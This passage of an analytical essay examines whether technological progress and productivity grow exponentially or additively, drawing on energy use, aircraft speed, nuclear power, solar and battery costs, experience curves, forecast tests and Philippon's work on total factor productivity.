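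Data centres have not so far returned US energy use to its old growth curve. In *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026), the EIA expects electricity demand to grow faster through 2027 than at any time since 2000, mostly because of data centres. But electricity is only part of energy use. The EIA's quarterly forecasts, reported in Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Energy Demand Dropping in 2026, Rising in 2027* (2026), imply total energy use of about 96 quads in 2026 and 97 in 2027, still below the 2007 record of 99.

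### Aircraft speed

In the 1830s the fastest passengers travelled by steam train at around 30 miles per hour. According to Berkeley Lab, the inventor George Westinghouse later wrote that trains were unlikely ever to go faster. Airliners cruised at about 200 miles per hour in the late 1930s and nearly 600 by the end of the 1950s. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, flew at about 1,350 miles per hour and crossed from London to New York in three hours. When it retired in 2003, the top speed of passenger travel fell by more than half. Crawford writes that ordinary airliners now fly slightly slower than they used to.

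Few people in the 1960s expected this. In a passage quoted in a *Book Review* of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall recalls that if you had asked people in 1962 what transport would be like in fifty years, they would have told you to look back at 1912.

Regulation is part of the explanation. Aircraft flying faster than sound create a shock wave, and in the 1960s the resulting sonic booms from military planes broke windows and dishes (Novak, 2026, *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights*). In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban removed many of the routes on which manufacturers could have recovered the cost of a supersonic airliner.

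But the ban didn't apply over the Atlantic, and Concorde flights there still never became affordable to the middle class. The ban also doesn't explain why ordinary jets, which fly below the speed of sound, stopped getting faster. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so airlines save a lot of fuel by flying a little slower.

Each further increase in speed also saves passengers less time. A 3,500-mile flight takes 17.5 hours at 200 miles per hour and 5.8 hours at 600. Doubling the speed to 1,200 saves another 2.9 hours, and doubling it again saves only 1.5. Time spent getting to and through airports stays the same. Economics therefore seems to explain most of the plateau, although the ban made a weak business case worse.

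The ban may end soon. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that on 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed to allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the ground stays within 0.11 pounds per square foot. An executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026).

Companies hope to meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. The plane flies high enough, and only slightly faster than sound, so that warmer air below bends the boom back up before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic's test jet, the XB-1, has already done this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). The technique works only up to about 1.3 times the speed of sound (860 miles per hour), which is much slower than Concorde.

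NASA is trying to make the sonic boom quieter by changing the shape of the aircraft. Its X-59 had made fifteen test flights and reached 95% of the speed of sound by early June, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). If these designs work, airlines can find out how many people will pay to fly faster over land.

### Nuclear power

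US reactors supplied 0.2 quads of energy in 1970, 2.7 in 1980 and 7.9 in 2000. Their output has stayed close to 8 quads a year since, and they provide about a fifth of the country's electricity. The number of reactors has fallen from a peak of 112 to 94, but each now produces more energy on average.

Orders for new nuclear reactors stopped long before output levelled off. Utilities ordered none for at least two decades after 1978, according to Reason's *How Green Is Your Crystal Ball?*. Output still nearly tripled between 1980 and 2000 because utilities were finishing plants they had already ordered. A forecaster in 1985 who looked only at output would have seen healthy growth and missed the lack of new orders.

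Exponential forecasts contributed to nuclear power's problems. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 report in which the Atomic Energy Commission extrapolated past growth in electricity demand to argue for nuclear plants. The commission also expected reactors to become cheap, and utilities subsidized early orders, often with government help. After 1973, electricity demand grew much more slowly. Reactor costs didn't fall as predicted, and orders disappeared.

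Reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. Those that US utilities finished in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, as those finished around 1970. Solar panels, by contrast, became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them.

Supporters of nuclear power often blame rising construction costs on regulators, who changed safety rules while plants were being built. Builders had to redo work and pay interest on their loans during the delays. This plausibly explains much of the increase. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the best-known turning point, came too late to explain why orders stopped, although it made matters worse for plants still under construction.

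An essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) offers a broader cultural explanation, in which rich democracies chose to give up nuclear construction, Moon landings and supersonic travel. This is more convincing for nuclear power, which attracted organized opposition, than for airliners, whose passengers mostly wanted cheaper tickets.

Weak demand can't fully explain the nuclear plateau either. US electricity generation doubled between 1973 and 2000, and much of the increase came from coal. Utilities could have built more reactors if they had been cheaper. Nuclear power's one-fifth share of US electricity isn't a technical limit, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors.

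Cost is still the main obstacle. The two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their original budget. Data centres have created new demand, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed Three Mile Island reactor that its owner plans to restart. But in the first three months of 2026, nuclear output was less than 1% higher than a year earlier. A large new reactor can take a decade to build, so recent interest could hardly have raised output yet.

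### A forecast for 2025, made in 1965

Suppose a forecaster in 1965 wanted to predict 2025 by extending past growth. Total energy use had risen from 33.5 quads in 1950 to 52.6 in 1965, a factor of 1.57 in fifteen years. Sixty years contain four such periods, so the exponential forecast is

52.6 × 1.57⁴ ≈ 318 quads.

A straight line adds the same 19 quads every fifteen years and reaches 129. The table gives the same calculation for energy use per person, and for travel speed based on the rise from 30 miles per hour in 1830 to 600 in 1960:

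| | 1965 | Exponential forecast for 2025 | Straight-line forecast for 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total US energy use (quads) | 52.6 | 318 | 129 | 96 |
| Energy use per person (million Btu) | 278 | 625 | 482 | about 280 |
| Airliner speed (miles per hour) | 600 | 2,400 | 860 | about 560 |

The exponential forecast for total energy is more than three times too high. Hall's 5% growth in energy use would have given nearly 1,000 quads, about ten times too much. Linear forecasts were much closer but were also too high every time. For energy per person and speed, the best forecast was no change, which would have seemed absurdly pessimistic in 1965. The figure for energy per person in 2025 assumes a population of about 342 million, and it would be about 4% higher under the EIA's older accounting.

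An extrapolation depends as much on the period chosen as on the type of curve. Airliners tripled in speed between 1936 and 1958, and at that rate they would now fly at about 12,000 miles per hour. Nuclear output grew about sevenfold between 1960 and 1965. After sixty more years of growth at that rate, nuclear plants would produce far more energy than Earth receives from the Sun.

Professional forecasters made similar mistakes. Craig and colleagues compare several forecasts with actual US energy use in 2000, which was 103 exajoules (about 98 quads). A 1963 study by the research group Resources for the Future predicted 141 exajoules. The last official forecast before the 1973 embargo assumed growth of 3.6% a year and predicted 201 exajoules. The later forecast was worse because growth had sped up in the late 1960s, shortly before it stopped.

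In the 1960s a forecaster named Starr also extrapolated the share of US energy used to make electricity. The share had been growing by 2.6% a year, and on that trend it would reach 50% by 2000, but the actual figure that year was 33%. The same trend would have taken the share to 100% around 2027, so a forecaster could have known that this exponential growth would soon have to end.

The California Energy Commission did better in the 1970s by asking what people used electricity for. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning by the end of the decade, so the commission reasoned that demand for it had little room to grow. It correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow. The method could have failed if people had bought much larger houses or kept them much colder, but household electricity use for air conditioning there barely changed between 1975 and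 1999.

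## Solar panels, batteries and forecast tests on many technologies

Exponential forecasts of American energy use and aircraft speed turned out far too high, but for years forecasts of solar power were too low. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 GW by 2030. Capacity passed 244 GW in 2016. By the end of 2025 it was about 2,800 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

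Forecasts of cost were no better. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that model energy, the economy and the climate together. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year, which adds up to 80% over a decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

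Many of these projections were scenarios, which show what would follow from a given set of policies, and governments then subsidized solar power more than the scenarios assumed. But Way and colleagues found that costs fell well below those in even the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest technical progress. Many models also set a minimum cost for solar, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

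Extending the exponential trend in installation didn't work either. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued. It still supplies well under a tenth. They contrasted this with an IEA scenario, one of several projections by the agency in this table:

| IEA projection | What happened |
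|---|---|
| 2009: 244 GW in total by 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
| 2014: 16% of electricity in 2050, in a scenario favourable to renewables | About half that share by 2025 |
| 2025: nearly 600 GW added in 2025, 700 GW in 2030 | 634 GW added in 2025 |
| 2026: 547 GW added in 2026, 632 GW in 2030 | Not yet known |

The last row shows what would be the first fall in annual installations for over a decade, according to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW in 2026, down from the 649 GW it forecast in August. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes most of that cut to China, where solar producers must now compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. But the consultancy Intertek CEA still expects nearly 650 GW (*Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026*, 2026).

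The IEA forecasts about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, as Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. Annual installations would stay around 600 GW, so total capacity would grow additively, by 20% in 2026 but only about 12% in 2030. The IEA's record is a reason to doubt this forecast, but its forecasts no longer err only on the low side. A year ago it expected installations to slow only slightly in 2026.

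### Prices of panels and batteries

All of these falls are adjusted for inflation:

| | Period | Change | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, per watt | 1956–2013 | $1,910 to $0.82 | 13% |
| Solar panels, per watt | 2013–2023 | $0.82 to about $0.23 | 12% |
| Large solar projects, per watt | 2010–2025 | down 88% | 13% |
| Lithium-ion battery packs, per kilowatt-hour | 2010–2025 | $1,474 to $108 | 16% |

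The first row comes from Farmer and Lafond. The 2023 price, converted here to 2013 dollars, comes from *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026). *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) gives the figure for whole projects, and McKerracher of BloombergNEF gives the figures for batteries.

Few products have become cheaper this steadily for this long, but the fall in battery prices may be slowing. The average price of a pack fell by 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, and BloombergNEF forecasts a fall of only 3% in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). But packs for storing power on the grid became 45% cheaper in 2025, ESS News reports.

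A change in prices over a year or two is weak evidence of a change in technology. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest fall partly to a glut of factories and intense competition, which can lower prices without making batteries cheaper to produce. Trade policy can also raise prices. Solar panel prices in the United States rose by 35% in the three months before new import measures took effect in December 2026.

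### The experience curve

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law, and write it as

cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*),

where *Q* is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how quickly cost falls with experience. When *Q* doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−*b*). The learning rate is the percentage saved per doubling, so a *b* of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%.

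Time doesn't appear in this formula. Costs fall exponentially over time only if cumulative production grows exponentially. If *Q* grows at a continuous rate *r*, then *Q* = *Q*₀*e*^(*rt*), and

cost = *a* × *Q*₀^(−*b*) × *e*^(−*brt*),

which falls at the constant rate *br*. In reverse, the formula gives *Q* = (*a*/cost)^(1/*b*), so a cost that keeps falling by the same percentage each year requires a *Q* that keeps growing by the same percentage.

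Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that cumulative production of solar panels grew at a continuous rate of 31.8% a year and that *b* was 0.38, which corresponds to a learning rate of 23%. Multiplying the growth rate by *b* gives a fall in cost of 12.1% a year, the same as the fall they measured directly.

The table below is for a product with a learning rate of 20%. In the second column, cumulative production doubles every three years. In the third, the factory makes the same number each year and has already made three years' worth at the start.

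| Year | Cost if cumulative production keeps doubling every 3 years | Cost if yearly production stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 |
| 9 | 51 | 64 |
| 21 | 21 | 51 |
| 45 | 3.5 | 41 |

In the second column, cost falls by about 7% a year throughout. In the third, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and cost falls by less than 1% a year over the last 24 years. A dollar there buys 25% more after three years but only 144% more after 45, so progress is slower than additive. Similarly, exponential progress in corn and chips required exponentially growing research effort.

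This matters for solar power because installation can't keep growing at its past rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. If the world instead installs 600 GW a year, as the IEA expects, the next doubling of capacity will take nearly five years and the one after that more than nine. At a learning rate of 23%, panel costs would fall by 5% to 6% a year during the first doubling and by less than 3% a year during the second.

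Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling exponentially with time. They expect $12–15 if costs follow Wright's law and installation grows more slowly. As they note, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, but the second forecast is still at least 50% higher.

Whether the fall in costs would slow depends on whether production causes it. The same curve could arise because cheaper panels attract more buyers, which raises production. Research also lowers costs, and *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a simple experience curve counts all the savings from research as an effect of production.

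Production in the Second World War helps test whether demand lowers prices, because governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study which found that higher demand did lower prices, but a simple exponential trend predicted prices about as well. Lafond and colleagues summarize work by the engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues, who found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where the number of new patents per year did not grow exponentially. Magee and Jeffrey Funk also found large improvements in technologies that nobody had yet produced in quantity. If these findings apply to solar power, panels could keep getting cheaper at nearly the same rate after installations level off.

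### Testing the forecasting rules

Researchers can test a forecasting rule on past data. They fit the rule to data from before a chosen date, forecast the following years, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each.

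The researchers compared six rules for forecasting costs. In the first, costs fall exponentially with time. The second is Wright's law, and the third is Wright's law with a year's delay. The fourth bases cost on annual production, as economies of scale would suggest. The last two combine Wright's law with either time or annual production. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with the exponential rule close behind. The combination of Wright's law and time fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

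The exponential did nearly as well as Wright's law because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, which makes the two rules almost equivalent. Solar forecasters now need to know which rule works better once production stops growing exponentially, and these data can't show that.

The size of the errors depended much more on the technology than on the rule. Using prices up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). They allowed for errors of up to a factor of about two after eleven years and five after twenty-one.

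Farmer and Lafond worked out how such errors should grow. They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. A shock has a permanent effect, so if a shortage of silicon makes panels 20% more expensive, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change. If shocks have a standard deviation of *K* and the forecaster has seen *m* yearly changes, then the variance of the error after *τ* years is

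*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. For solar panels *K* is about 0.15, which gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | With 33 years of data | With 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.3 |
| 20 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 4.5 |

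Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead from short stretches of data. The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts but were larger, because good years tend to follow good years. Allowing for this raises the typical ten-year error for solar from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.1. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than the trend.

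The forecast for solar panels has held up well. It projected that the price would fall 10% a year, from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.30 in 2023. The actual price in 2023 was about $0.23, well within the expected error.

Later tests gave similar results. Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with the exponential on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they used the actual figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to past data on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), again using actual production. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges, but the forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate. These ranges can be very wide. Way and colleagues forecast that solar electricity will cost $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour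 in 2050 if the world moves quickly to clean energy.

Baumgärtner and Farmer's newer study splits costs into parts, using data from 65 countries for solar and 68 for wind. Solar panel costs and solar's other costs, such as installation, have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper each year, but wind's other costs have not fallen. If turbines and other costs start at $50 each and only turbines get cheaper, turbines cost $18 after 25 years and the total is $68, and the total can never go below $50. The total cost of wind therefore can't keep falling at its past rate, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect it to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. They suggest that wind turbines became cheaper by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install, while solar panels stayed about the same size.

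### How widely improvement rates differ

Knowing that a technology improves exponentially doesn't tell a forecaster how fast. These figures are from Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover different periods for different technologies:

| Technology | Change in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
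| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 17 years |
| Milk (United States) | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | +1% | – |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | – |

After twenty years, a dollar buys 22,000 times as many transistors but only about 1.5 times as much milk. It would be hard to tell exponential progress from additive progress in milk over that time.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The size of the yearly shocks rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. They cite work by Magee and Christopher Benson that uses patents to explain some of the differences in rates. Way and colleagues explain that mineral and fossil fuel prices are about what they were a century ago because better methods of finding and extracting these resources have only made up for the loss of the most accessible deposits.

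### Selection bias

Researchers can test forecasts only on technologies that have records, and people are more likely to keep records of things that improve. Lafond and colleagues took their data mostly from previously published experience curves, which they acknowledge probably creates a "strong sample bias". Many of their series are for chemicals and come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they cover the post-war boom and end before the oil shocks.

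Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including data from the years they then forecast, which a real forecaster wouldn't have had. Some technologies improve for a while and then stop, and dropping any of these would have removed some of the worst forecast errors.

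Datasets that cover more technologies show less progress in cutting costs. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the "vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. One of their examples is capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes a large set of experience curves, compiled by Dosi and colleagues, in which many technologies became more expensive as production grew.

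Choosing technologies before anyone knows how they will turn out avoids this bias. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* does this when it picks coming breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges its forecasts poor. Those forecasts test the editors' judgment as much as they test technology, but their poor record shows how hard it is to identify in advance a technology that will do as well as solar panels.

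The apparent rate of progress also depends on what is measured. The cost of solar electricity has fallen steadily, but this measure ignores when the electricity arrives. Several large markets now have so much solar power at midday that it sells for less, and operators sometimes have to switch panels off. If the measure included the cost of supplying power after dark, it would have fallen more slowly, at least until batteries became cheap. Other measures can understate progress. Farmer and Lafond's data on television sets, for example, track price but not picture quality.

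Selecting technologies after the fact can make trends look more reliable than they were. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 technologies tend to get 10% cheaper each year, the other 900 have no trend, and all of them have yearly cost shocks as large as solar's. After five years, about 50 of the 100 improving technologies will have become at least 10% cheaper per year on average, and so will about 60 of the other 900, by luck. Someone who bets that all 110 trends will continue will be wrong more than half the time, but a researcher who later drops the technologies that stopped improving will conclude that the trends were reliable.

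With a longer record, such as the 33 years of data Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, luck would produce fewer than one such case among the 900. So an exponential forecast is reasonable for a technology that has improved exponentially for decades, at least for the next ten years or so and with an error of about a factor of two. It is a poor default for a new technology that has had only a few good years. Even a long record can't rule out a slowdown once production stops growing exponentially.

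## Total factor productivity

Solar panels and chips have improved exponentially for decades, but each is a small part of what people buy. Total factor productivity (TFP), economists' usual proxy for technology, covers the whole economy. The most direct challenge to Crawford's exponential baseline comes from Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, who argues that TFP grows additively in nearly every country with good data.

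Philippon first made the argument in 2022. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested it again with stricter methods in a draft from February. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Chad Jones, who proposed the equation for research.)

### A straight line since 1947

If *A* is the level of TFP, the additive model is

*A*(*t*+1) = *A*(*t*) + *b*,

and the exponential model is

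*A*(*t*+1) = *A*(*t*) × (1 + *g*).

Both models add random noise, and both let the trend, *b* or *g*, drift a little from year to year.

Set US TFP at 1 in 1947, and it has gained about 0.025 a year since. Output per hour grows faster than TFP, because better technology makes it worth investing in more capital. If capital earns 30% of income and its cost stays constant, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power of 1/0.7, which gives these figures:

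| Year | TFP | TFP growth | Output per hour | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.7 | 1.4% |
| 2027 | 3.0 | 0.8% | 4.8 | 1.2% |

If TFP grows additively, output per hour still rises by a larger amount each year, so living standards don't stagnate. But the percentage growth rates of both TFP and output per hour eventually approach zero.

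Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US TFP for 1947–1983 and extended both to 2019. They fit the early years equally well. TFP had reached about 1.9 by 1983, so repeating the same absolute gain over the next 36 years would take it to about 2.8, and repeating the same percentage gain would take it to about 3.5. It ended up close to 2.8. Measured in absolute terms, US TFP growth has not slowed since the Second World War. The post-war part of the slowdown that Gordon describes appears because equal absolute gains are a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

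### Testing ten-year forecasts

A single split of the data might favour one curve by luck, so Jones and colleagues repeatedly used both models to forecast US TFP ten years ahead, with data from 1890 to 2022. They left out the war years 1942–1946. For each forecast, they estimated the trend from earlier years only.

Each model gives a probability for every possible level of TFP ten years later. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a model loses heavily for being confident and wrong. If *D* is the additive model's lead in total score, then

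odds on the additive model = starting odds × *e*^(0.25 × *D*).

Jones and colleagues started with a probability of 0.9 on the exponential model, or odds of 1 to 9 for the additive model. A lead of about 9 for the additive model makes the two models equally probable, and a lead of about 21 raises its probability to 95%.

Jones and colleagues added the factor of 0.25 to the usual formula because that formula assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, and its result can swing to near certainty on noisy data. The factor also helps with double counting. Ten-year forecasts from consecutive years overlap by nine years, so one surprise can affect ten scores.

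The additive model's probability stayed around 0.1 until the 1970s. Before the First World War, growth was too slow to tell the curves apart, and neither model could predict the acceleration of the 1930s. From the 1970s the probability climbed towards 1, and after a brief dip in the 2000s it was near 1 at the end of the data. Forecasts five or fifteen years ahead gave the same result.

When Jones and colleagues used only the years 1909–1949, which Solow studied in his 1957 paper on TFP, the probabilities hardly changed. So exponential growth was a reasonable assumption when economists adopted it, and most of the evidence against it comes from the decades since.

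At recent growth rates, the exponential and linear curves are only about 0.5% apart after ten years. Most of the exponential model's recent errors must therefore come from its estimate of *g*, which lags behind a falling growth rate. A forecaster could revise *g* downwards faster, but Philippon replies that this only imitates a straight line. It also might not help much, since the exponential model's post-war forecasts became slightly worse when Philippon let the trend adjust twice as fast in his 2023 revision.

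In the same revision, Philippon checks how often the additive model would win by chance. He simulated 5,000 economies in which TFP grew exponentially for 73 years, with the same average growth and volatility as in the post-war United States. The additive model forecast better in about a quarter of them, but by as much as in the real data in only 2%. That share was 4% among simulated economies that happened to grow more slowly in their second half.

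These simulations make it unlikely that the United States had a constant growth rate and a run of bad luck. But to test the stagnation thesis, we need an exponential model with breaks in its growth rate.

### Other countries and professional forecasters

Jones and colleagues also compared the models in 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. The additive model had smaller ten-year errors in 22 of them, and in the median country its typical error was 44% smaller. They name Ireland as the exception, but their table of errors shows that the exception was Greece, where the additive model's typical error was 59% larger.

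Taiwan's TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017. With growth that fast, linear and exponential paths soon diverge, and Taiwan stayed close to the linear one, as did South Korea. The evidence from China is unclear because its TFP stagnated until about 1980, then took off, and sped up again in the 2000s.

These results are weaker evidence than 23 separate tests would be, because many of these countries grew quickly after the war by adopting technology that the United States already had. That kind of growth slows as a country catches up, so an exponential model would have overestimated their TFP even if frontier technology were growing exponentially. The US result matters more, because the United States had few countries to copy.

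The additive yardstick does show slowdowns elsewhere. Philippon gives the average yearly gain in TFP, measured in units of US TFP in 1947:

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |

Gains in total factor productivity in the euro area and Japan fell by more than half, to well below those in the United States, so the end of catch-up growth can't be the whole explanation. If exponential growth is the standard, nearly every rich country seems to be failing, which makes it harder to identify the countries with problems specific to them.

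Earlier tests used GDP instead of TFP. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) compared linear and exponential models of GDP per person in 18 rich countries between 1960 and 2013, and concluded that exponential growth is doubtful. It also describes a 2006 study that found linear growth in 15 of 20 countries, though that study looked at total GDP and used little formal statistical analysis. If income per person grows in a straight line, its growth rate is falling faster than Philippon's model implies, because additive TFP growth should make income curve upwards.

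Cowen pointed out on Marginal Revolution that GDP in advanced economies did look exponential, at least until recently. Philippon finds that a quadratic curve fits US GDP per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential curve, which is 13% off by the end of the period. But he puts little weight on this because many rising curves fit well in hindsight.

Jones and colleagues then asked which model professional forecasters seem to use. They converted ten-year forecasts of output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and projections by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, into forecasts of TFP. The survey's forecasts matched the additive model with a probability near 1. The council's did too, until it published unusually optimistic ones between 2017 and 2021. The additive model also predicted actual TFP better than either group, especially between 2010 and 2020.

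This doesn't show that forecasters expect linear growth, because extending the recent slow percentage growth for another ten years would have produced almost the same numbers.

In February, the abstract of *Is Growth Additive?* claimed strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". Jones and colleagues released a new version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2026. Its abstract claims strong evidence only for the United States, where it calls growth "conditionally additive", and describes the international data as consistent with the additive model. This narrower claim is closer to what the evidence supports, given the problem of catch-up growth and the unclear result for China.

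### Breaks and general-purpose technologies

The post-war line can't extend far into the past, because it would put US TFP at zero in 1907. Philippon therefore lets the slope change at certain dates. In the US data since 1890 he finds one break. He dates it to 1933, though it could lie anywhere between the late 1920s and the Second World War. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, the yearly gain rose from 0.017 before the break to 0.057 after it. He attributes the increase to industry finally using electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale.

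For earlier centuries, Philippon estimates TFP from British GDP per person and finds breaks around 1650 and 1830. This is his full series, with TFP set at 1 in 1930:

| Period | TFP at the start | Gain per year | Gain as a share of starting TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.3 | 0.00105 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.9% |
| 1930–2020 | 1.0 | 0.0418 | 4.2% |

The early breaks are uncertain because the British figures don't account for hours worked. People may have produced more after 1650 partly by working longer, as cottage industries spread. The size of the last jump is also doubtful. The gain rises ninefold in 1930, the year Philippon switches from British GDP per person to American TFP. In the American data alone, it slightly more than triples.

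Philippon suggests that each year there is a 0.5% to 1% chance that a new general-purpose technology changes how much TFP rises per year. The new yearly gain is proportional to the level of TFP at the time. Suppose this happens once a century, and each new technology sets the yearly gain at 3% of current TFP. TFP then goes from 1 to 4 in the first century and from 4 to 16 in the second. Growth is additive within each century but exponential from one century to the next, at an average of 1.4% a year. So even on Philippon's account, the right baseline could be a straight line over several decades and an exponential over several centuries.

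In his response, *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Crawford found the evidence for the twentieth century compelling and accepted that slowing growth is normal if the model is right. But if growth over the very long run has been faster than exponential, as he thinks, the breaks must have become larger or more frequent, and a constant yearly chance of a break doesn't explain why. The jumps in Philippon's series do get larger, but three breaks are too few to establish a pattern, and the 2026 draft doesn't model when breaks happen or how big they are.

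Crawford also wonders whether the next general-purpose technology is late. It isn't by Philippon's estimate, because a 0.5% to 1% chance of a break each year gives a 39% to 63% probability of going 93 years without one. Crawford asks why computers didn't cause a break. Philippon speculates that the effect of electricity was fading by the late 1970s and that computers brought a pickup from the late 1980s. Crawford thinks the main effect of computers may be still to come, just as the main effect of electricity didn't come until the 1930s.

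Long forecasts are less certain than they look because a new break could occur. Philippon used the additive model to forecast that US GDP would grow by 59% from 2020 to 2060 if the population stayed constant, with a range of 42% to 76%. The exponential model gave about 100%, with a range of 60% to 160%. Philippon considers the narrower range an advantage, but it does not account for the chance of at least one new break within forty years, which he estimates at 18% to 33%.

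### Whether ideas add or multiply

Philippon doubts that new ideas usually multiply the effect of old ones. A microscope can help researchers find new molecules that improve people's health, but growth would be exponential only if those molecules also helped people build better microscopes, which would lead to more molecules, and so on. Similarly, Weil's example of an inventor who starts work in a better lab would produce exponential growth only if the inventor's work led to even better labs.

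The difference between the models matters over long periods. Philippon calculates what would have happened if US TFP growth had sped up in 1910 instead of around 1930. In the exponential model, TFP would now be 58% higher and output per hour about twice as high. In the additive model, TFP would be 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. He considers the exponential result wildly implausible. This is an appeal to intuition, and people who think that earlier electricity would also have brought earlier computers may not share it.

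Jones and colleagues conclude that *φ* in Chad Jones's equation is close to zero for the whole economy, although it would have to be negative if a growing number of researchers produced constant gains.

### Free parameters and noise

A LessWrong post, *Report likelihood ratios*, criticized the statistics in Philippon's 2022 paper a few weeks after it appeared. The post calculated that, with simple noise, the US data since 1954 were about 50 times as probable under the additive model as under the exponential model.

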